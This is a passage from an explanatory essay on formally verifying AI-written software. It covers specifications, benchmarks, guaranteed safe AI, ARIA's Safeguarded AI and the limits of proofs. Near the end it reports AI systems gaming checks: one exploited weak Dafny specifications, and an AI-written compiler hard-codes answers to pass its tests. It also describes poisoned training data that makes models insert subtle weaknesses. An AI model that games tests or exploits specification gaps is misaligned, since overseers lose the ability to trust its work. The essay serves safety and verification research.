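This shows that the two programs share the properties in S. It doesn't show that N satisfies R unless every program that satisfies S also satisfies R, and nobody can establish that from the code alone.

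### When matching the old program is enough

Sometimes people want the old behaviour. A team that translates a program into another language, or reorganises its code without changing what it does, needs to prove that for every valid input x:

N(x) = O(x)

A list of properties like Daikon's would be too weak when a new program must behave like an old one, because the new program could satisfy every property and still differ elsewhere. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses translation from C to Rust as an example, and requires both that the new code match the old code's behavior and that it not contain certain kinds of security flaw. These conditions conflict if the old program has such a flaw, so somebody has to decide where the new program should behave differently.

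Tolmach and Klaus suggest a check that takes less work, which is to compare the two versions on generated inputs, as researchers did with Claude's Python interpreter. It would not find the bank's bug, because both versions would reject a $50 withdrawal from an account that holds $50.

A description inferred from code can still help people find bugs if the property to check comes from somewhere else. For example, an accurate description of the bank's program would include the faulty comparison. A model checker could then test that description against the property "a customer can withdraw the whole balance" and show a case where the property fails. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors.

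### Measuring whether a description matches the code

The result is reliable only if the description matches the program. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ description lists a system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them, much like the bank account's table of states and events. The systems ranged from a lock of about 200 lines to the more than 5,000 lines of Java that ZooKeeper's servers use to elect a leader.

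SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, a later article by the benchmark's developers, explains why they needed a careful test. They had asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses a published protocol, Raft, to keep copies of its data on several servers in agreement. Claude's description had valid syntax and ran in TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, but it was essentially the description in the appendix of the Raft paper. A proof about it would have shown that the protocol works, but not that Etcd implements the protocol correctly.

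The benchmark checks whether a description has valid syntax, whether TLC can run it, whether it conforms to the code, and whether it satisfies a set of invariants supplied with the task. The conformance test works like this:

1. Engineers add logging statements to the real system and run it.
2. A tool cuts the log into short windows. Each contains the state before an action, the action, and the state after it.
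3. For each window, TLC checks whether the same action in the description can lead from the first state to the second.
4. The tool reports the share of windows that pass for each action.

For example, each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from every other server, but a description written by Claude Sonnet also kept the old votes. If a server changed its vote, the log showed one vote from that server while the description produced two, so that window of the log failed the check. The description also blocked any message from a later election round than the server's own, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then handles the message.

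This test covers only what happened while the system was running. In one trial, the log contained no example of a particular lock operation, so the test could not assess that part of the description. A description can also pass by being too permissive, since every window would pass if its actions allowed any new state. The invariants guard against this, because such a description could reach states that break them.

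On the SysMoBench benchmark, leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They did well on simple locks and badly on distributed systems. A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are variations on the problem of getting servers to agree. Published descriptions of that problem are common, so the benchmark is good at showing when models recite them but provides less evidence about how models handle unfamiliar software.

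These scores are for language models working without specialised tools. SIGOPS reports that coding agents, which can explore a whole code base, already do much better, and that the team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and invariants. Inference from behaviour alone went much worse in the original experiment. When Cheng and colleagues gave one agent only the logs, its descriptions failed the check for whether they would run.

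This weakness is common. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, reviewed 34 studies and found that language models generally handled syntax well but struggled to get the meaning right. Specula's scores suggest that better agents can overcome this when they have the code and a way to check their work. But even a perfect description of what a system does may not capture what its designers required, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

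### Recognising pedestrians

Some components have no formal requirement and no old program to copy. A self-driving car, for example, usually recognises pedestrians with a neural network that receives an image as millions of numbers and outputs whether it contains a person. People can easily state this requirement in English, but nobody has a formula that separates images with pedestrians from those without. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for analysing such systems, calls writing a formal specification for these components "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Sanjit Seshia and colleagues had already listed formal specification among five main challenges in verifying AI in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

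One property that engineers can specify is robustness near a known example. Let x₀ be a photograph of a pedestrian and f(x) the network's answer for an image x. The network is robust around x₀ if:

for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε, f(x) = f(x₀)

Verifiers can prove this for some networks, and the proof rules out cases where faint noise makes the network miss a pedestrian. But if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof no longer applies. Robustness is also a kind of consistency, so it has the same weakness as the bank's inferred specification. If the network wrongly answers "no pedestrian" for x₀, a proof of robustness shows that it gives the same wrong answer for every image within ε of x₀.

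Engineers can also set limits on the surrounding system. For example, they can require a car to stop at least 2 metres short of any pedestrian. This is a condition on positions and speeds, so they can state it even though they can't define "pedestrian" in pixels. *VERIFAI* takes this approach and analyses the recogniser as part of the whole system, so an error counts only if it leads to something dangerous.

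A limit on the car can even produce a requirement for the recogniser. Suppose the car travels at speed v, brakes at a constant rate a, and must stop a distance m short of a pedestrian standing d metres ahead. If the network takes t seconds to notice the pedestrian, the car stops in time when:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d − m

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away and the margin is 2 metres, the car can travel another 18 metres before it brakes, so the network has 1.8 seconds to detect the pedestrian. Missing the pedestrian in one image is harmless, but if the network misses the pedestrian for two seconds, the car can't stop before reaching them.

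The formula says nothing about how often the network will meet that deadline on a real street. As *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains, engineers often prove that a system M has a property P only together with a description of its environment, E:

E, M ⊨ P

For the car, E would have to describe how streets, weather, clothing and cameras produce images. *VERIFAI* generates scenes from a probabilistic description and can use a simulator to turn them into sensor data. These tests can find only the dangerous scenes that the simulator can produce.

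### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this arrangement to powerful AI systems in general, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, and provides either a proof that the specification is met or a limit on the probability of harm. People don't need to understand how the AI works, because they rely on the verifier's check.

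This is a larger version of checking AI-written code against a specification. The world model for the bank's withdrawal method can be little more than the preconditions on the method's inputs, while the one for a household robot has to cover homes and the people in them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Among world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. They concede that people may not be able to write an accurate model of something as complex as the economy by hand, in which case AI would have to learn it from data or write it as a program.

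An AI could also learn the safety specification, for example by observing what people choose. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences. A driver who always slows down near a school with a speed camera might care about the children or want to avoid a fine. Both explanations fit every recorded drive there, but they predict different behaviour near a school without a camera.

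### What a learned world model does to a proof

Suppose a verifier proves that a car's plan is safe for n steps according to a learned world model. Suppose also that, at each step, the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the car makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a thousand, this guarantees only a 55% probability of staying safe for one minute. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 96.5% for an hour and 75% for eight hours. The car may well be safer than this, because not every error in the world model causes a collision, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

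The proof is certain, but ε is an estimate. As with a language model's programs, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free trials. At ten steps a second, that is 83 hours of driving, and in practice much more, because moments a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same test. The estimate also assumes that future streets will resemble the recorded ones. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection to relying on road tests, since people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, but it applies equally to a world model learned from those roads.

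A planner can make the problem worse by choosing the actions that the world model rates best, since some rate well only because the model is wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary driving could then understate the error on the plans the car follows. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a system using a world model is safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that tools can analyse and whose error people can measure. This would help engineers estimate ε, but they would still have to measure it under conditions like those the agent will face.

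### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, programming failures account for only about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission.

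Dickson's hardest case is a machine that makes DNA. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, Dickson argues, a verifier would need to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. This is a strong objection to proving that a sequence can't cause harm. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The objection is much weaker there, because the proof needs a definition of those pathogens but not a simulation of the body.

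Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from one of the proposal's supporters, accepts that the guarantees concern a model of the world but argues that the model only has to include everything that could really happen, so it doesn't have to be exact. For the car, engineers could assume only that nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, without predicting where a pedestrian will walk. After two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres of their starting point, and the verifier would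 have to prove the plan safe for every position in that circle.

This answers the demand for an exact simulation, but too cautious a limit can make the model useless. Some people run faster than 3 metres per second. If engineers raise the limit to cover a sprinter who might be behind any parked car, the self-driving car may never be allowed to move. The argument therefore depends on whether a world model can be broad enough to be true while still being narrow enough to be useful. The answer probably differs a great deal between a warehouse and a city street.

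The reply also recommends a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with sensor readings and switches to a simpler, safer controller if they differ. The monitor would detect a pedestrian running at 5 metres per second, but not one the recogniser had missed, unless another sensor picked up the person.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that people could inspect such a model. They also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down. This is an advantage because it lets a regulator read and challenge those assumptions.

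### Where the research stands in 2026

Dalrymple launched the largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

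The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to train special ones to write world models and proofs. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, reports in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million intended for that training went into tools for writing and checking formal descriptions. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

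ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority, while existing projects continued. One early idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power and water systems. A firewall handles messages in defined formats, so engineers can describe much of its environment exactly.

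ARIA changed direction because AI was progressing so quickly, so the decision doesn't show that the critics were right. It moves most of the effort to software, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both accept that formal verification is useful. Their main objection, about systems that act among people, remains largely untested. Ammann plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, though the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

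## Which risks a correct proof limits

Suppose the bank's staff have read and approved a page of conditions, an AI has written the program, and a verifier has accepted a proof that the program meets the conditions. An account could still be overdrawn, because the proof rules out mistakes in the code but not in the specification, the assumptions or the tools.

### A limit on the remaining risk

Take one kind of harm, such as an overdrawn account, and one period, such as a year. If a verifier has accepted the program, then:

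P(harm) ≤ P(the specification permits the harm) + P(an environment assumption is false) + P(the trusted base is faulty)

If the trusted base is sound, the proof is valid. If the environment assumptions are also true, the running program does only what its specification permits. If the specification also forbids the harm, the harm can't happen. The harm therefore requires at least one of these three conditions to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failure, even if the failures are related.

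Without a proof, the sum has a fourth term, the chance that the code departs from its specification. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Source of harm | Without a proof | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The code departs from its specification | 10% | 0% |
| The specification permits the harm | 3% | 3% |
| An environment assumption is false | 2% | 2% |
| The trusted base is faulty | 0.1% | 0.1% |
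| Upper limit on the risk | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The proof removes the coding-error term but doesn't change the others. With these numbers, a perfect verifier, compiler and processor would lower the limit by only 0.1 points more, while halving the chance of a bad specification would lower it by 1.5. The trusted-base term is small but not zero. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug, since fixed, that let Lean mark a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked.

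A specification either permits an overdraft or it doesn't, so the 3% is a degree of confidence, not a frequency. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) discusses Littlewood's similar idea that a program may be perfect and that engineers can estimate the probability that it is. The slides *What Does V&V Achieve?* (Rushby, 2010) define perfect software as software that never fails in operation, however long people use it. Rushby judges failure against the critical claims about the system rather than the specification, because the specification may itself be flawed.

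### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Nobody has good estimates of these terms for AI-written software, but there is evidence about where bugs occur in verified programs that people wrote. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data on several servers consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and other faults. They found 16 bugs:

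| Where the bug was | Number | Matching term in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification permits the harm |
| Code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | An environment assumption is false |
| Verification tools | 3 | The trusted base is faulty |
| Verified protocol code | 0 | The code departs from its specification |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi's developers expected each client request to arrive in one piece, so a partial request could crash the server. Verdi also deleted the old copy of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

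One of these 11 appeared in code that Coq had generated from a verified program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory, and the server crashed. The proof applied only to machines with unlimited memory, where the function would have returned the right list.

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The system did so anyway, but when researchers changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the verifier still accepted the program. Without the feature, if a bank customer's phone sent a $50 withdrawal, got no reply and sent it again, the server would take $100. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that "linearizability", the property they had proved, did not include handling each request only once. Even experts can disagree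 about what a technical term means, and the researchers thought users would expect linearizability to include this guarantee.

The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program. If the solver crashed, the build program ignored the error message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. None of the bugs was traced to the parts of the verifier that handle proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement. They found none. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. The comparison favors the verified systems, because the unverified ones were larger, had more features and had many more users to find bugs. Still, finding no protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked,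 since these protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

AI-written software has since shown a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that, besides the error in Lean's runtime, tests of lean-zip revealed a crash in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory.

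The faulty parts of the three distributed systems were usually only a few hundred lines long, so thorough testing is practical. The researchers' tests for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The assumptions behind seL4

A project can help reviewers by listing its assumptions. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that its C code follows a formal specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else has to be true:

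| Part of the system | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code, about 340 lines for ARM processors | It is correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal description predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly |
| Start-up code, about 1,200 lines | It leaves the kernel in a consistent state |
| Devices that write directly to memory | They are absent or behave properly |
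| Ways for information to leak (confidentiality proof only) | The hardware description includes all the relevant ones |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because their hardware description does not include timing. They also rely on a partly informal argument about how the kernel's own memory accesses behave. For some processors, they do not have to assume that the compiler is correct, because a separate tool can check the compiled code against the C source. They also assume that the proof assistant works and that its logic is consistent, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause trouble.

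This list would also apply to a bank that ran its account program on seL4. For example, a faulty network card that can write directly to memory could change a balance without the withdrawal code running.

Some environment assumptions are hard to notice until they fail. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, give the example of "row-hammer" attacks, in which heavy use of some memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring ones. Formal descriptions of computers had assumed that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Another example is Spectre, a weakness that became public in January 2018. To save time, processors start running instructions before they know whether the program needs them, which can leave traces from which an attacker can work out secret data. A proof that ignored these traces would still be correct about the formal description, but the description would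 not match the chip.

The same paper reports that over 8,300 web pages mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained on its website that the proofs do not guarantee this. The actual guarantee is hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

With a correct proof, security reviewers don't have to search thousands of lines of C for violations of the specification, so they can spend their time on the proof's assumptions.

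### What a functional specification leaves open

A functional specification defines which results a program must return for which inputs. The bank's Dafny specification for withdrawals relates the old balance, the amount requested, the sum paid and the new balance. A method could satisfy it and still take an hour to answer or need more memory than the cash machine has.

Speed is hard to prove because it depends on the machine. In a post from December 2025, Keles points out that modern processors use caches and predict which instructions come next, so the number of steps in a program is a poor measure of its running time. It is often easier to time the program on the real hardware.

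Running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a program checks a four-digit PIN from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. It accepts the right PIN and no other, so it meets its functional specification. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first digit is correct. Someone who could time the program precisely and guess without limit would need at most 40 attempts, ten for each digit, instead of 10,000. A program that always compares all four digits in the same amount of time returns the same answers without this leak.

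seL4 itself had a leak that its functional specification allowed. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, leaked information through its choices. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, nobody had designed it to keep programs isolated from one another. In 2013 the team completed a proof that programs could not learn each other's secrets through the channels in its description, but only for a version with a different scheduler, which gives each group of programs fixed turns.

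Specifications also omit behaviour that nobody thought to mention. If the bank's conditions cover only balances and payments, a program could meet all of them and still send every customer's transactions to an outside company.

### The refinement paradox

When a specification leaves a choice open, the programmer may normally settle it in any way the specification allows. Researchers call this refinement. For example, a specification might require every receipt to carry a four-digit reference number without stating which one. A program that numbers each day's receipts from 0001 would refine that specification, as long as the machine prints fewer than 10,000 a day.

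A program that prints the customer's PIN as the receipt's reference number would also refine the specification. The proof takes one line, because the specification requires only a four-digit number and the PIN is one, but anyone who finds the receipt would learn the PIN.

*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) describes the simplest form of this problem, the refinement paradox. Let h be a hidden value, v a visible one and T the set of values either can take. The specification is "choose v from T", and the program is "set v to h". The program is a correct refinement, even though it fully reveals h, about which the specification reveals nothing.

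An ordinary functional specification cannot catch this because it judges one run at a time. A receipt with the number 4821 is acceptable whether or not 4821 is the PIN. The leak becomes visible only in a comparison of two runs, where changing the PIN also changes the receipt. Noninterference is a property that makes this comparison. For a program whose output depends only on a public input x and a secret s, it requires:

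for all x, s and s′: output(x, s) = output(x, s′)

Here, "output" means everything an observer can see. The program that prints the PIN fails, because PINs of 4821 and 7350 give different receipts. The program that numbers its receipts in order passes, because the PIN has no effect on them.

Morgan's solution changes what counts as a correct refinement. It tracks the set H of hidden values that an observer still has to consider possible after seeing the output and reading the code. H contains all 10,000 PINs under the specification, but only one after the program prints the PIN. A program that used the reference number to show only whether the PIN is odd or even would leave 5,000. Morgan's rule rejects both programs because a refinement may never make H smaller than the specification allows.

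Another response is that the specification is at fault. McIver's *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003) quotes Roscoe's objection to calling a process secure if it is "allowed to behave as though it were insecure". On this view, the bank should have specified the reference number exactly. That is sensible for a receipt, but large designs leave many choices open on purpose, and settling them all in advance would mean writing much of the program. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) extends Morgan's approach from single programs to systems with several participants.

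### Code from an untrusted author

The comparison with model-driven architecture is weakest here because a template has no aims. If the bank's design doesn't specify the reference number, the template fills it in the same way for every customer, as its maker decided. That decision could be a bad one, but the template doesn't change how it fills in the number according to what the model checker might miss.

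A language model can learn in training to exploit gaps in a check, as Tan's Dafny system did with weak specifications. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives another example, a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks. De Moura, who created Lean, writes that the compiler contains hard-coded answers that satisfy its tests but would not work for other programs. Neither case requires intent to do harm. De Moura also warns that attackers could tamper with a language model's training data so that it inserts subtle weaknesses into its code. A system that had acquired harmful goals of its own would pose a similar problem.

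The author therefore affects how much a gap in the specification matters. If the other conditions hold, harm requires both that the specification permits it and that the program does it:

P(specification permits it) × P(program does it, given that the specification permits it)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first probability is 3%. If a template would use the gap by accident one time in a hundred, the product is 0.03%. If a trained system would find the gap and had some reason to use it, the product could be close to 3%. The upper limit is 3% for both authors, but it greatly overstates the risk from the template.

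Fonseca and colleagues attribute the reliability of verified code to the rarity of matching mistakes. A verified component breaks a property that its developers meant to prove only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching one. People who make both kinds of mistake independently will rarely produce a matching pair. But a system that tries many programs until one passes can find such a pair, so the two mistakes are no longer independent.

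The bank also has a stronger reason to demand proofs when it doesn't trust the author. If language models improved until the chance of an accidental coding error fell from 10% to 1%, the proof in the invented table would lower the limit by only one percentage point. But a valid proof would still protect the bank from an author that deliberately breaks any rule in the specification, which a low accident rate doesn't do.

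### Requirements that narrow the gap

The bank can add conditions about behaviour that its functional specification leaves open, as seL4's developers did. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved limits on what a program can write to and on how its privileges can change. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe further additions, including noninterference and a calculated upper limit on the kernel's running time.

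For the bank, the additions might look like this:

| Behaviour left open | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| The receipt reveals the PIN | Changing the PIN never changes the receipt |
| The withdrawal code alters another customer's account | It can write only to the account named in the request |
| A request takes an hour | Every request finishes within two seconds |
| The server handles a repeated request twice | Each request number changes the balance at most once |

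Noninterference is often too strict. The code that checks PINs has to reveal whether a guess was right, so its output must depend on the secret PIN. The bank therefore has to state which information the program may release, and that statement can be wrong.

Restricting privileges avoids some of this work. Suppose the bank puts the code that prints receipts in a separate component with no access to PINs and no connection to the internet. If the operating system enforces these restrictions, and no other component passes it a PIN, the receipt cannot reveal one, whatever the printing code does. The bank then doesn't need a specification that anticipates every way of hiding a number in a receipt, but it must trust the operating system, which is why a verified kernel is useful.

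The component that checks PINs still needs access to them, so it needs the strictest specification. It can also be small enough for people to read all of its code.

Each addition brings its own assumptions. seL4's confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not information that leaks through timing, and it depends on somebody configuring the system correctly. Murray and van Oorschot also warn that developers may have to change the software or restrict how people use it to keep a proof's assumptions true. For instance, seL4's fixed turns can leave the processor idle when the current program has nothing to do.

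### One specification in many programs

If proof becomes easy, many companies will probably reuse the same published specifications. Suppose 100 banks each write their own rules for withdrawals, and each set of rules has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of leaving a particular gap. On average, three banks will have it. If all 100 use one specification with the same 3% chance, the average is still three, but there is now a 3% chance that all 100 have the gap. An attacker who finds it at one bank can then use it at the other 99, even if a different AI wrote each bank's program.

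Sharing also has advantages. A hundred banks can afford to have more experts examine one specification than each could for its own, which should lower the 3%. Fonseca and colleagues recommend reusing specifications for a similar reason. When somebody finds a gap, one edit corrects it, but every bank then has to check its program against the new version and install any repair. Until a bank does this, its old proof remains valid for the old specification, so the verifier will not report a problem.

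### Whether proof can replace code review

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects people to stop reading AI-written code once it comes with a proof. The argument is mainly about cost. The first proof of seL4 took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, about half a working day per line, and for most software the bugs would have cost less than the proof. AI makes proofs far cheaper, and it can write bad ones safely because the checker will reject them. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty then moves to writing the specification, and that AI may lose subtleties when translating the specification from ordinary language, but calls this "a manageable risk".

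De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. De Moura also wants the verifier to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura adds that two of Lean's independent proof checkers have now been verified themselves.

Keles is also optimistic about formal verification but thinks people claim too much for it. People don't need to review the proofs, but they still need to review the definitions, the formal description of the machine and the verifier. Before AI, readers could assume that a verified compiler or kernel had a meaningful specification, because researchers had staked years of work and their reputations on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software by a thousand, so that assumption is no longer safe. Some parts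 of a program, such as its user interface, have no complete definition of correctness to prove them against.

The evidence favours Keles. De Moura is right that no amount of searching produces a valid proof of a false theorem, but a weak specification gives the AI an easier theorem to prove, and Tan's system took advantage of that. Kleppmann's argument holds for the properties in the specification. A proof that withdrawals cannot exceed the balance replaces a reviewer's check of that property, but the reviewer might also have noticed that the code prints the PIN. Skipping the review loses that second check, unless the bank has added a requirement against printing the PIN or removed the program's access to it. Translating business rules into a specification also carries a risk that someone has to manage. In a 2026 test, even the best AI agent's specifications failed on more than a fifth of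 the tasks, and those tasks had much clearer descriptions than most business rules.

*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) argues that whether a specification suits its purpose is also not a purely technical matter. De Moura makes a related point about medical devices and voting systems, where somebody has to decide what "correct" means. Publishing a formal specification shows everyone which definition the program follows, but it doesn't settle disputes over what the definition should be.

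Keles proposes that people stop describing software as "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program have been proved, and what the proof relies on. The bank's statement might read: "We have proved that no sequence of deposits, withdrawals, fees and corrections takes a balance below zero, provided that the database handles them one at a time and nothing else can change a balance. We have not proved anything about running time, what receipts reveal, or pending card payments." A reviewer who read this would know to check the database settings first.
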